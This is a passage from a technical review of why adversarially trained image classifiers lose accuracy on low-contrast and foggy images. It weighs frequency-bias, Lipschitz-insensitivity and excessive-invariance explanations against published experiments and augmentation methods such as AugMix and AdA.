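| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |

The best evidence for this account is that removing fine detail with a low-pass filter reproduces the pattern seen in robust models, with gains on noise and blur and losses on contrast and fog. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowers accuracy by 9.2 points more on contrast than on clean images, 4.2 points more on fog and 1.1 points more on brightness. A high-pass filter has the opposite effect on ImageNet, raising accuracy by nearly 5 points on contrast and more than 7 on fog.

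The low-pass filter does not explain the whole effect. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 model in the same comparison had an extra drop of about 23 points on contrast, more than twice that of the low-pass model.

Finally, Yin and colleagues plotted each model's change in accuracy, relative to the vanilla model, against the share of each corruption's energy at high frequencies:

share = ‖H(x′ − x)‖² / ‖x′ − x‖²

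Here x′ is the corrupted image and H keeps only the waves with at least three cycles in both directions. For noise spread evenly across frequencies, the share is (27/32)², or about 71%. The noise-trained, adversarially trained and low-pass models all tended to gain accuracy on corruptions with a high share and lose accuracy on those with a low one. A model trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations, gained accuracy on nearly all corruptions.

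One adversarial training case in the plot fits poorly. Yin and colleagues set out to explain the large contrast shortfall that Ford and colleagues had reported. But their own vanilla model was weaker on low-contrast images, and their adversarially trained model trailed it by an average of 5 points on those images, compared with 9 points on clean images. In that comparison, adversarial training caused an extra drop on fog but not on contrast.

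### What the account predicts for contrast and brightness

The contrast transform changes each pixel by

x′ − x = (c − 1)(x − m)

which is the image itself, without its mean, multiplied by a constant. The change therefore has the image's own spectrum, except at zero frequency, where it vanishes. Since photographs are strongest at low frequencies, contrast reduction counts as a low-frequency corruption. The factor c − 1 cancels from the high-frequency share, which is the same at severity 1 as at severity 5 if rounding is ignored.

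This label can mislead, because contrast reduction multiplies every wave except the average by the same factor c, whether the wave is coarse or fine. At c = 0.15, the outline of a ship and the texture of its paint both keep 15% of their strength. A model that relies on coarse structure loses the same fraction of its signal as one that relies on detail, so the spectrum alone gives no reason to expect it to do worse.

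Brightness makes a sharper test. A uniform shift without clipping adds the same b to every pixel, so

F′(0, 0) = F(0, 0) + N² b

and no other wave changes. Its high-frequency share is exactly zero, and no corruption can have a lower one. If robust models lose accuracy in proportion to how far a corruption lies towards the low end of the spectrum, brightness should harm them more than fog or contrast does. The observed harm is much smaller: the adversarially trained network that Yin and colleagues tested classified 87.3% of clean images and 87.1% of brightened ones.

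The benchmark's brightness change is less pure than this, since clipping and the scaling of colours both spread some of it to other frequencies. But measuring the actual images does not rescue the prediction. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, gave each corruption in CIFAR-10-C a score that rises with the weight of low frequencies in it. They also trained vanilla and adversarially trained networks, from whose accuracies the extra drop follows by subtraction:

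| Corruption | Low-frequency score | Extra drop under adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.85 | 16.1 |
| Colour saturation | 12.28 | −0.8 |
| Contrast | 12.14 | 20.1 |
| Brightness | 12.01 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.62 | −40.3 |

The score separates noise from the other corruptions, but it cannot separate the harmful low-frequency corruptions from the nearly harmless ones. For example, contrast and brightness have almost the same score, but their extra drops differ by 18 points.

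Results from the high-pass networks suggest why brightness does so little damage. Their filter removes the zero frequency, so an unclipped uniform shift would never reach the network. Yet the benchmark's brightness change lowered the filtered network's accuracy on ImageNet by 5.8 points, nearly as much as the 6.5 points lost by the vanilla network. On CIFAR-10 the drops were 1.0 and 1.3 points. Most of the harm must therefore come from clipping and altered colours, and very little from the shift itself.

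A defender of the account can reasonably answer that average brightness is not structure. Networks might rely on slow waves, which show where the large light and dark areas are, while largely ignoring the average. Convolutional networks can do this easily. They compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and if the weights w add up to zero, then

Σ w(x + b) = Σ wx

so a uniform shift has no effect. Contrast reduction multiplies the same sum by c. This revision fits the brightness results, but it explains them by how the network responds to a shift, which the frequency of the corruption does not reveal.

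The tests with added waves also provide little evidence about uniform brightening. In the lowest-frequency band of random noise, the zero frequency carries only about a ninth of the energy on average. The central point of the heat maps represents a uniform shift, of 0.125 on CIFAR-10, but the colour channels vary independently, so it mostly tests tints. Sun and colleagues built 192 test sets of noise centred on different frequencies, called CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F, to expose weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. They started at one cycle per image and left out zero because noise at that frequency is a constant.

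### Training on noise with fog's spectrum

If a corruption's frequencies determined how well training carries over to it, then noise with the same frequencies as fog should prepare a network for fog. Yin and colleagues tried this. They measured the typical strength of the fog corruption at every frequency, generated random noise with the same strengths, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this "fog noise" added. Accuracy on the real fog corruption fell at every severity:

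| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained on fog noise (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Heat maps showed that the training had made the network more robust to added low-frequency waves, but this robustness did not carry over to fog. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high-frequency disturbances while losing little of the picture, but can't ignore low-frequency ones without losing much of it.

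In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) trained networks against attacks confined to chosen frequencies. On every dataset they tried, training against low-frequency attacks gave good robustness to such attacks. This finding is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Both groups made networks more robust to added low-frequency disturbances, and Maiya and colleagues did not test theirs on fog.

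Another explanation is that a strength spectrum leaves out how the change lines up with the image. Take a contrast reduction to c = 0.15, which subtracts 85% of the image's variation. Adding that 85% instead of subtracting it would produce a change with exactly the same strength at every frequency, but the picture would have 185% of its original contrast. Random noise of the same strengths is unrelated to the picture, so on average the energies add up:

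contrast reduction: 0.15² = 0.02 of the original energy

matching noise: 1 + 0.85² = 1.72 of the original energy

The noisy picture thus varies about 1.3 times as much as the original, while the faded one varies 0.15 times as much. To classify the noisy picture, the network must separate a full-strength object from interference. The faded picture has no interference apart from rounding, but the network must respond to a weak signal. Training on noisy pictures does not necessarily help with faded ones, and may hurt if it teaches the network to ignore weak variation.

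Fog adds a haze to the picture and lowers its contrast. The haze always makes the picture paler, whereas fog noise darkens it as often as it lightens it. An analysis based on added noise captures the interference from the haze but may miss the loss of contrast. It would miss nearly all of the effect of contrast reduction, which weakens the picture without adding anything to it.

Adding waves during training sometimes helps. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, included them among the alterations that AugMix blends together and got better accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than with AugMix alone. Sun and colleagues' training method, FourierMix, comes closer to rescaling. It multiplies the strength of each wave in an image by a random factor and shifts its position slightly. They compared it with noise training for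 smoothed classifiers, using a consistency penalty in both cases. The average certified radius on clean images was 0.535 for both methods, but on the five low-frequency corruptions it was 0.346 with noise training and 0.384 with FourierMix. FourierMix also moves and distorts the images, so the rescaling may account for only part of this modest gain.

### Later frequency studies

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) supports the claim that dependence on low-frequency components makes a network vulnerable to fog. Şirin, Hou and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images of tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, in which texture matters more than shape. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest-frequency components, even though the finer ones predicted the class better. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%. Removing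 the lowest-frequency components from both training and test images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. CIFAR-10 networks used a wider range of frequencies and were less affected by fog. None of these networks had robust training, so the study does not support the claim that robust training creates the dependence.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, conclude that robust networks' preference for low frequencies is probably a by-product rather than the source of their robustness. They studied networks trained to match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to attack. The more robust of these networks were also more sensitive to the lowest frequencies, with a rank correlation of 0.87. To test whether this sensitivity produced the robustness, they trained other networks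 on pictures in which they had scrambled everything except the low frequencies. This shifted the networks' frequency preference much further than the brain recordings had, but robustness to attack improved only modestly.

Adversarial training might likewise cause some other change in the network that leads to both a preference for coarse structure and poor accuracy on faded images. Shao and colleagues did not test faded images, so their experiment suggests this possibility but does not confirm it or rule it out.

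A preference for low frequencies also does not predict robustness to corruptions in general. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They measured the preference as accuracy on images without fine detail, divided by accuracy on clean images. Across all 48 networks, the preference had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on corrupted images. Among the adversarially trained networks, a stronger preference went with lower accuracy on corrupted images, as the account would suggest. But those networks differed only in the kind and size of the attacks used in training, and larger attacks could independently strengthen the preference and lower the accuracy. The study also averages over many corruptions, so gains on noise could cancel losses on fog and contrast.

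Chan and colleagues changed the preference directly. During training, they computed how strongly the loss depends on each pixel and added a penalty that pushed this pattern towards low or high frequencies. Pushing an ordinary network towards low frequencies left clean accuracy unchanged and raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3%. Accuracy on contrast changes fell by 1.7 points, not much more than the reported spread of about one point in each figure.

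They also applied the penalty to networks trained against a weak, one-step attack. Pushing these networks towards low frequencies lowered accuracy under contrast changes from 44.1% to 42.0%, but clean accuracy fell by even more. Pushing them towards high frequencies raised accuracy under contrast changes to 50.9%, although clean accuracy fell slightly. This favours the account, but the spread was 3 to 4 points, and the 7-point gain is small compared with the 34 points by which their fully adversarially trained network trailed the vanilla one.

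On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks almost certainly make less use of fine detail than ordinarily trained ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, kept only the central 16 × 16 block of frequencies in the test images, a quarter of the full spectrum. An adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%. They also found that the ratio of the average signal in the network's first layer to the signal's variation across the image was 6.36 after adversarial training and 2.03 after ordinary training.

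The larger ratio describes the size of the signals, and a large signal need not help the network distinguish a cat from a dog. A large average in the first layer may be a nearly constant offset that later layers ignore, so the ratio does not establish that the network depends on average brightness. Such a dependence would make the mild effect of brightening even harder to explain.

The shift toward low frequencies may be largely specific to small images. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in an attack most affected a network's output. On CIFAR-10, these moved from high to low after adversarial training. Ordinary ImageNet networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated this sensitivity further. Similarly, when they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10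 but about 35% on ImageNet. If ordinary ImageNet networks already depend so heavily on coarse structure, robust training has less room to increase that dependence. Yet Rusak and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were more than 30 points behind ordinary ones on contrast changes.

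## Insensitivity to small differences

In a severely faded photograph, only small differences in pixel values distinguish the object from its background. A model that robust training has made insensitive to such differences cannot recognize the object, which could explain why robust models lose so much accuracy on low-contrast photographs and so little on bright ones. Part of this argument follows arithmetically from the contrast formula, but the rest depends on how trained networks respond to nearly featureless images, which researchers have rarely measured.

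### Fading brings images closer together

Take two photographs x and y with the same mean m in each colour channel. After contrast reduction by a factor c, their difference is

x′ − y′ = [m + c(x − m)] − [m + c(y − m)] = c(x − y)

The distance between them shrinks to c times its original value in any norm. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, every such pair is one twentieth as far apart as before.

A robust classifier needs some distance between images of different classes. Suppose that it correctly labels x′ a dog and y′ a ship, and that it keeps both answers under any change of size up to ε. The image halfway between them lies c‖x − y‖/2 from each. If that is no more than ε, the classifier would have to call the halfway image both a dog and a ship. Correct and stable answers are therefore possible only if

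c‖x − y‖ > 2ε

Under the ℓ∞ norm, two images can differ by at most 255 steps at any pixel, so at c = 0.05 the faded versions differ by at most 12.75 steps. At the common training radius of 8/255, the condition requires a difference of more than 16 steps. No classifier can label two such pictures correctly and be stable within 8/255 around both.

At CIFAR-10-C's c = 0.15, two images avoid the strict conflict if their originals differ by more than 107 steps in at least one colour value, as most pairs of photographs probably do. The strict conflict therefore covers only the faintest ImageNet-C images, on which vanilla models fail too, and cannot explain the large shortfalls at milder settings.

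### A limit on how fast scores can change

A weaker form of the argument uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply a function can rise or fall. A function s has the Lipschitz bound L if

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs. Let s be a classifier's score for "dog" minus its score for "ship", so that a positive value favours the dog. If s(x) = 6 and L = 2, no change shorter than 3 can turn the answer into "ship".

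Some networks have layers that limit how much the output can change when the input changes, so they provide a guarantee without the random sampling used in randomised smoothing. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) compares several designs. A standard convolutional network has 83.4% accuracy but no certified accuracy, while an earlier Lipschitz design, SOC-20, has 76.4% accuracy and 61.9% certified accuracy at the smallest radius.

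After fading, the bound becomes

|s(x′) − s(y′)| ≤ cL‖x − y‖

so the greatest possible separation between the dog and the ship shrinks by the same factor c. If their leads were +3 and −3 and used the full slope that the bound allows, a contrast factor of 0.05 reduces the separation from 6 to 0.3 at most.

A small lead still gives the right answer if it has the right sign. The trouble comes from the answer that the classifier gives to a flat image f, in which every pixel has the mean colour. Suppose it prefers "dog" there by a lead of h. A faded ship y′ lies only c‖y − f‖ from this flat image, so the classifier still answers "dog" whenever

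h > cL‖y − f‖

Robust training that lowers L without lowering h would therefore give more faint pictures the flat image's answer.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, gave a completely black image to several ordinary modern networks, including ResNets and a vision transformer, and found that they strongly favoured particular classes. It is unknown whether robust training changes h as well as L.

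Nobody seems to have published a test of Lipschitz-bounded networks on low-contrast photographs, although it would be the most direct test of the argument. *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (2023), a software package for building such networks, includes an example that tests one on images with random pixel noise. The bounded network kept its accuracy with noise of up to about 80% of the full pixel range, while an ordinary network quickly lost accuracy as the noise increased. Adding noise does not reduce the contrast of the original picture, so this result does not predict how the network would handle a low-contrast one.

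### How close faded photographs come to a flat colour

Suppose that the pixel values of an ImageNet photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, and those of a CIFAR-10 photograph 0.2. Severity 5 then leaves the following:

| | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast factor | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Spread before fading | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Spread after fading | about 3/255 | about 8/255 |
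| Farthest a pixel can start from the mean and end within 8/255 of it | 160 steps | 53 steps |

The spreads are assumptions, but published distances support the one for CIFAR-10. Contrast reduction moves an image by 1 − c times its distance from the flat colour. Kireev and colleagues report average movements between 2.80 and 9.51 for the five severities, and all five imply an original distance of about 11.2. For an image with 3,072 values, that distance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20.

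On ImageNet-C, if a channel's mean is between 95 and 160, all its pixel values start within 160 steps of that mean. If all three channel means are in this range, the contrast reduction therefore brings the whole photograph within 8/255 of a flat colour. A model whose output was truly constant within that distance would give the same answer for every such photograph with the same average colour. On CIFAR-10-C, if pixel values followed a normal distribution, about 30% would remain more than 8/255 from the mean, so such a model could still use the strongest light and dark areas.

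The ℓ2 results of Kireev and colleagues rule out this literal version as a full explanation. At contrast severity 5, an average CIFAR-10 image is still an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7 from the flat image of its colour. That is seventeen times the training radius of 0.1, at which their robust model had already lost much of its accuracy on contrast. If the model's output were constant only within 0.1 of each flat image, almost none of the test images would fall in that region. If insensitivity causes the loss, it must extend well beyond the training radius.

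### Why brightness is different

An unclipped brightness shift leaves the differences between images unchanged:

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

Adding the same constant to every pixel of two pictures doesn't change the distance between them, so a Lipschitz-bounded classifier can separate the brightened pictures as widely as the originals. The shift also doesn't bring a photograph any closer to a flat colour, because the difference between each pixel and the mean stays the same.

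Insensitivity to small differences should therefore do little harm on brightened photographs, except where clipping has removed much of the detail. This fits the results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which lose almost no extra accuracy on brightened images but do lose accuracy on fog, which lowers contrast. It doesn't clearly explain the TSS model's extra drop on severely brightened ImageNet photographs, unless clipping made the remaining differences too small for the model to use.

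### Reading faint images without a fixed threshold

Shrinking distances do not by themselves force a classifier to make mistakes. Geng and colleagues prove this with networks that have no bias terms, the constants that a network normally adds to its internal signals. Convolution, pooling and the usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, all pass on a positive scaling factor unchanged. Multiplying the image by k therefore multiplies every class score by k:

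s(kx) = k s(x)

The leads shrink with the image, but their order stays the same and so does the predicted class.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% accuracy to 57.8% when the test images were multiplied by 0.15, and to 21.8% at 0.05. A version trained without biases had 73.8% accuracy at every factor, down to 0.0001. Batch normalisation was replaced because it rescales signals using stored statistics, which would break the scaling rule.

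Unlike the contrast benchmark, the test scales images towards black instead of towards their own mean, and it cannot have rounded pixel values to 8 bits at a factor of 0.0001. None of the networks had robust training either. But the result suggests that ordinary networks fail because a bias acts as a threshold that a signal must exceed, and this threshold stays the same size when the image fades.

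The bias-free network classifies pictures of a dog and a ship differently however faint they are, so its answer must change arbitrarily close to black. Any classifier that recognizes pictures at every contrast is therefore unstable around a featureless image. It can still be stable around ordinary photographs, which are the images that robust training uses.

### Stability only near the training images

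Adversarial training requires a network to keep its answer constant only within ε of each training image. Reducing a typical photograph to a flat colour changes it by far more than ε, so the objective doesn't constrain the network's answers on flat images or the faint images close to them. A network could meet the objective and still be sensitive to small differences between faint images, for instance by first rescaling each input to a standard contrast.

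In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how far the stability extends. They reduced the contrast of the test digits, fading them towards mid-grey, then attacked the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues on the faded images. They scaled the attacker's limit by the same factor as the contrast, so a factor of 0.7 lowered the limit from 0.3 to 0.21. If the network had adjusted to contrast, the attack should have succeeded about as often as on the original images.

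| Contrast factor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack (%) | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Attack success, scaled limit (%) | 9.7 | 15.2 | 52.3 | 82.5 |
| Attack success, original limit (%) | 9.7 | 75.2 | 94.9 | 98.6 |

The network classified the faded digits as accurately as the originals but lost most of its stability. Zhang and colleagues report similar results for certified defences. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, a contrast factor of 0.9 and a scaled limit raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 19.2% without lowering accuracy.

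The faded digits were easier to attack, which contradicts the idea that robust training makes a network insensitive everywhere. A fixed threshold would explain the result better. Fading the digits towards mid-grey raises the black background to 15% of full brightness, which uses up half of the 0.3 margin that the network learned to tolerate. However, the fading was mild and digits are nearly black and white, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to photographs at 5% or 15% contrast.

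### Penalising sensitivity directly

Kireev and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty for how steeply the loss changes with the pixel values. This reduces sensitivity to small differences without training on noisy or adversarial images. If insensitivity makes low-contrast images harder to classify, the penalty alone should lower accuracy on them.

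This network's accuracy was lower than the vanilla model's by 8.3 points on contrast and 5.4 on fog, but by only 1.4 on brightness. Its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower. Subtracting that loss leaves extra drops of 6.6 points for contrast and 3.7 for fog, and none for brightness. The paper's tables give slightly different overall averages for this network, so the split between clean loss and extra loss may be off by about half a point.

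This reproduces the pattern seen with adversarial training, though the effect for contrast is a bit more than half as large. It is the closest to a direct test of the insensitivity account, but the penalty lowers the slope only at training images and does not impose a Lipschitz bound everywhere. The penalty may also change which image features the network uses, for instance by making it rely more on coarse structure.

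A network's resistance to the worst small change does not by itself predict how much accuracy it loses on low-contrast images. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest mistake more than noise training did, while noise training was better at raising the amount of random noise a network could tolerate. Yet the noise-trained networks lost far more accuracy on low contrast.

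Noise training could make a network ignore faint detail simply because the noise is stronger than the detail. At contrast severity 5, the pixel values of a typical CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of only 0.03, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is more than three times as strong. But averaging over an 8 × 8 patch reduces this noise to 0.0125, so a network could in principle suppress it and still detect large faint shapes.

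### Excessive invariance

Robustness researchers call a classifier excessively invariant when it ignores changes it should notice. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found this failure in ordinary networks across several tasks and designs. The paper attributes it partly to the standard loss function, which it extends to encourage a network to use all the features relevant to the class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones.

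Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered image x* that satisfies three conditions:

- it lies within ε of the original image x
- the classifier gives x* and x the same answer
- people assign x* to a different class

Researchers altered images of handwritten digits, bringing each closer to a similar image of a different digit, and asked 40 people to label the results. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new digit for 21 of 100 images. On images whose label had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 never did.

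The clearest example is a certified network with a proof that guarantees 87% accuracy under changes of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered within that limit, the network kept the original label for 96% but matched people's labels for only 63%. On 50 digits that one researcher altered by hand, it matched people's labels for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the alteration has made that label wrong.

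Networks also became too invariant to changes larger than the training radius. Those trained at 0.2 were more vulnerable than an undefended network to altered digits at 0.3 and above, and even training below 0.1 increased the vulnerability. If something similar happens with photographs, it would help explain why training at very small radii lowers accuracy on contrast changes. These experiments show that robust networks can miss meaningful changes, but they don't test faint ones, because the altered digits were at full contrast.

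Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to features that predict the class in the training data and survive large perturbations, but are not the ones people use. In their example, the number of pixels above half brightness helps identify an 8. A severely faded picture can have all its pixels on the same side of such a threshold, which would make the feature useless.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives an example with photographs that is closer to fading. An attack on a bobsled photograph erased the kerb and drew faint images on the white background, at a radius of 16/255, which the paper describes as the norm for testing ImageNet networks. A network stable at that radius would have to ignore those images. Any two photographs faded to severity 5 of ImageNet-C also lie within 16/255 of each other if they have the same average colour, so a network stable around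 one would give both the same answer.

### Scaling the radius to the contrast

If a fixed radius is too large for faint pictures, the radius could depend on the image. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) argue that an image's contrast helps determine how large a change must be before people see a different object. In their examples from CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, high-contrast images attacked at large radii still show the original object, while low-contrast ones begin to show another. They support their hypothesis only with these examples and did not measure people's answers.

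*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) offers some support from experiments on trained networks. Separate networks trained on images at different contrasts had roughly equal clean accuracy, but those trained at higher contrast were generally harder to attack. Doubling the contrast makes a fixed perturbation half as large relative to the image. In several tests with very small perturbations, however, the networks trained on double-contrast images did worse than those trained on the originals.

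Addepalli and colleagues keep the same maximum radius for all images but, for the largest perturbations, let the network's prediction move partly towards the class that the attack has drawn in the image. Compared with a leading form of adversarial training, their method raised average accuracy on corruptions from 75.8% to 76.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.7% to 54.9% on CIFAR-100. They also used AutoAugment in training, which could account for some or all of these gains, and they do not report results for contrast separately.

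If the radius were proportional to each image's spread, both sides of the original inequality would shrink by the factor c, which would remove the conflict. For example, an image with a spread of 51 steps and a radius of 8 would have a radius of 1.2 after fading to 15%. But photographs that faint are probably rare in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so scaling the radius would change little unless the training set also included faded pictures.

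## Training on the transforms themselves: range, form and transfer

Training on faded pictures takes little extra computation, and for ordinary networks it removes nearly all of the accuracy loss on low-contrast photographs. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, call this contrast augmentation. Each time the training program selects a photograph, it fades the picture towards mid-grey, to a random contrast level between 1% and 100%, with the formula Geirhos and colleagues used in their tests on people. The number of training images stays the same.

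### Contrast augmentation on ImageNet

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner took five networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained each for five more epochs with this augmentation. The table gives each network's percent accuracy on the ImageNet validation images before and after the extra training.

| | 5% contrast: before | After | 15% contrast: before | After | Full contrast: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
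| InceptionV3 | 49 | 75 | 74 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| ResNet50 | 7 | 71 | 40 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| VGG16 | 15 | 65 | 53 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| NASNetMobile | 27 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 71 | 71 |

At 5% contrast, the level ImageNet-C uses at severity 5, fine-tuning raised ResNet50's accuracy from 7% to 71%, three points below its accuracy at full contrast. At 1% contrast, where the original networks performed at chance, the fine-tuned networks reached 40% to 60% accuracy. Most of the improvement came in the first epoch, and later epochs mainly helped at 1% and 5% contrast.

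This is further evidence that severely faded photographs still show their objects, since training cannot restore lost information. However, if the program kept the faded pixel values as fractions, the networks received detail that ImageNet-C loses by rounding to whole numbers. The benchmark also fades each picture towards its own mean, whereas the program faded every picture towards the same mid-grey, which may be easier to correct for.

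Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner also trained three designs from scratch for ten epochs, changing one factor at a time. With contrast augmentation, every network kept its full accuracy down to 5% contrast. Without it, the choice of optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) made some difference at low contrast, and the architecture made very little. Details of training can therefore make two vanilla models differ greatly on faded images, which may partly explain why the vanilla models of Ford and colleagues and of Li and colleagues scored so differently on severe contrast.

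Fine-tuning barely changed the networks' weights. In all five networks, the weights before and after had a correlation of at least 0.99, with the largest differences in the first few layers. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner looked for a layer or filter whose activity separated the faded images a network classified correctly from those it got wrong, and found none.

The fine-tuned networks were no better or worse on blur and noise, but they did better on images brightened by gamma correction, which replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. At γ = 0.3, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.50 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.81, so the picture gets much lighter without clipping. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on images brightened this way and fell by at most about 2 points on images darkened by gamma correction. This brightening also squeezes the lighter tones together, which may be why training on contrast helped.

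The success of contrast augmentation does not show why models lose accuracy on faded images. Vanilla and adversarially trained models are both trained on few such images, so lack of exposure can explain why both lose accuracy, but not why the adversarially trained model loses far more. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner did not study robust networks, so their results do not show whether contrast augmentation would work as well alongside adversarial training.

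### AutoAugment, AugMix and adversarial augmentation

Training methods that vary images more broadly also do well on contrast, even without a contrast operation. AutoAugment uses a search algorithm to choose image operations, such as rotations and colour changes, and how often and how strongly to apply them, to maximise accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests them. On CIFAR-10-C, the resulting network still classified 95.3% of low-contrast images correctly, against 82.3% for the baseline network, and 96.4% of brightened images, against 94.9%. On ImageNet, with images corrupted in memory, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 56.6% on contrast and from 69.8% to 74.1% on brightness. Clean accuracy rose by about one point or less on each dataset.

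AugMix passes three copies of an image through separate random chains of operations, averages the results with random weights, and blends that average with the original:

x̃ = m x + (1 − m) [ w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x) + w₃T₃(x) ]

Each T is a chain of up to three operations, the weights w add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Five of the nine available operations move or distort the picture. The other four change its tones. Posterise reduces the number of tones, equalise spreads them evenly, autocontrast stretches them to the full range, and solarise inverts every pixel above a threshold.

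AugMix also leaves out the benchmark's brightness and contrast operations, but its blending can produce a loss of contrast. Suppose that solarise inverts a light patch of the picture, and that the blend gives the original a weight of w and the inverted copy the rest. The patch becomes

w x + (1 − w)(1 − x) = c x + (1 − c)/2, with c = 2w − 1

This is the formula for fading towards mid-grey. At w = 0.6, the patch keeps 20% of its contrast. AugMix therefore trains the network on some faded regions, though it rarely fades a whole picture this way.

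Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, let an adversary choose the alteration. Their method, AdA, starts from a network that turns one image into another, such as one trained to sharpen small pictures. Slight changes to this network's weights make its output differ from the original in colour, texture or sharpness. AdA searches for the changes that most raise the classifier's loss:

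min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ν of L(θ, G(x; φ + δ), y) ]

Here G is the image-to-image network, φ is its weights and δ is the change to them. The norm is the largest relative change in any layer, and ν is 0.015. The objective has the same form as in ordinary adversarial training, but the adversary changes G's weights instead of the pixels. If the resulting image differs too much from the original by a standard measure of structural similarity, the program blends some of the original back in.

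Calian and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with each method. The table gives accuracies in percent, with those for the corruptions averaged over the five severities. The AdA version shown uses the sharpening network.

| Training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 91.2 | 89.9 | 71.4 | 83.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 55.2 | 66.1 |
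| AdA | 93.4 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| AugMix | 96.1 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| AdA with AugMix | 96.2 | 95.8 | 94.7 | 92.4 |

Another table in the paper lists slightly lower error rates for AdA and AugMix combined, 3.9% on brightness and 4.7% on contrast. Most of the improvement comes from AugMix. With AugMix alone, contrast reduction lowers the network's accuracy by about 2 points from its clean accuracy, compared with about 20 for the vanilla network and 36 for the adversarially trained one.

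AdA's search was essential to its gain on contrast. When Calian and colleagues changed the weights of the image-to-image network at random within the same limit, contrast accuracy was 71.8%, about the same as for the vanilla network. Two search steps raised it to 87.4%. Both versions could produce the same alterations, so the gain depended on which ones the classifier was trained on.

On ImageNet, the gains were again much larger for contrast than for brightness. AugMix raised contrast accuracy from 36.7% to 53.1%, and adding AdA with all four of its image-to-image networks raised it to 59.5%. The same two steps raised brightness accuracy from 64.2% to 65.3% and then to 67.0%.

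A classifier can have some resistance to attack and still be accurate on faded images. Calian and colleagues combined AdA and AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts the weights and signals of image-to-image networks by hand-written random rules. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier had 93.8% accuracy on contrast and 18.6% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. Under the same attacks, the vanilla network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 67.1%. It is unclear whether a network could resist attacks as well as the adversarially trained one and still classify faded images accurately.

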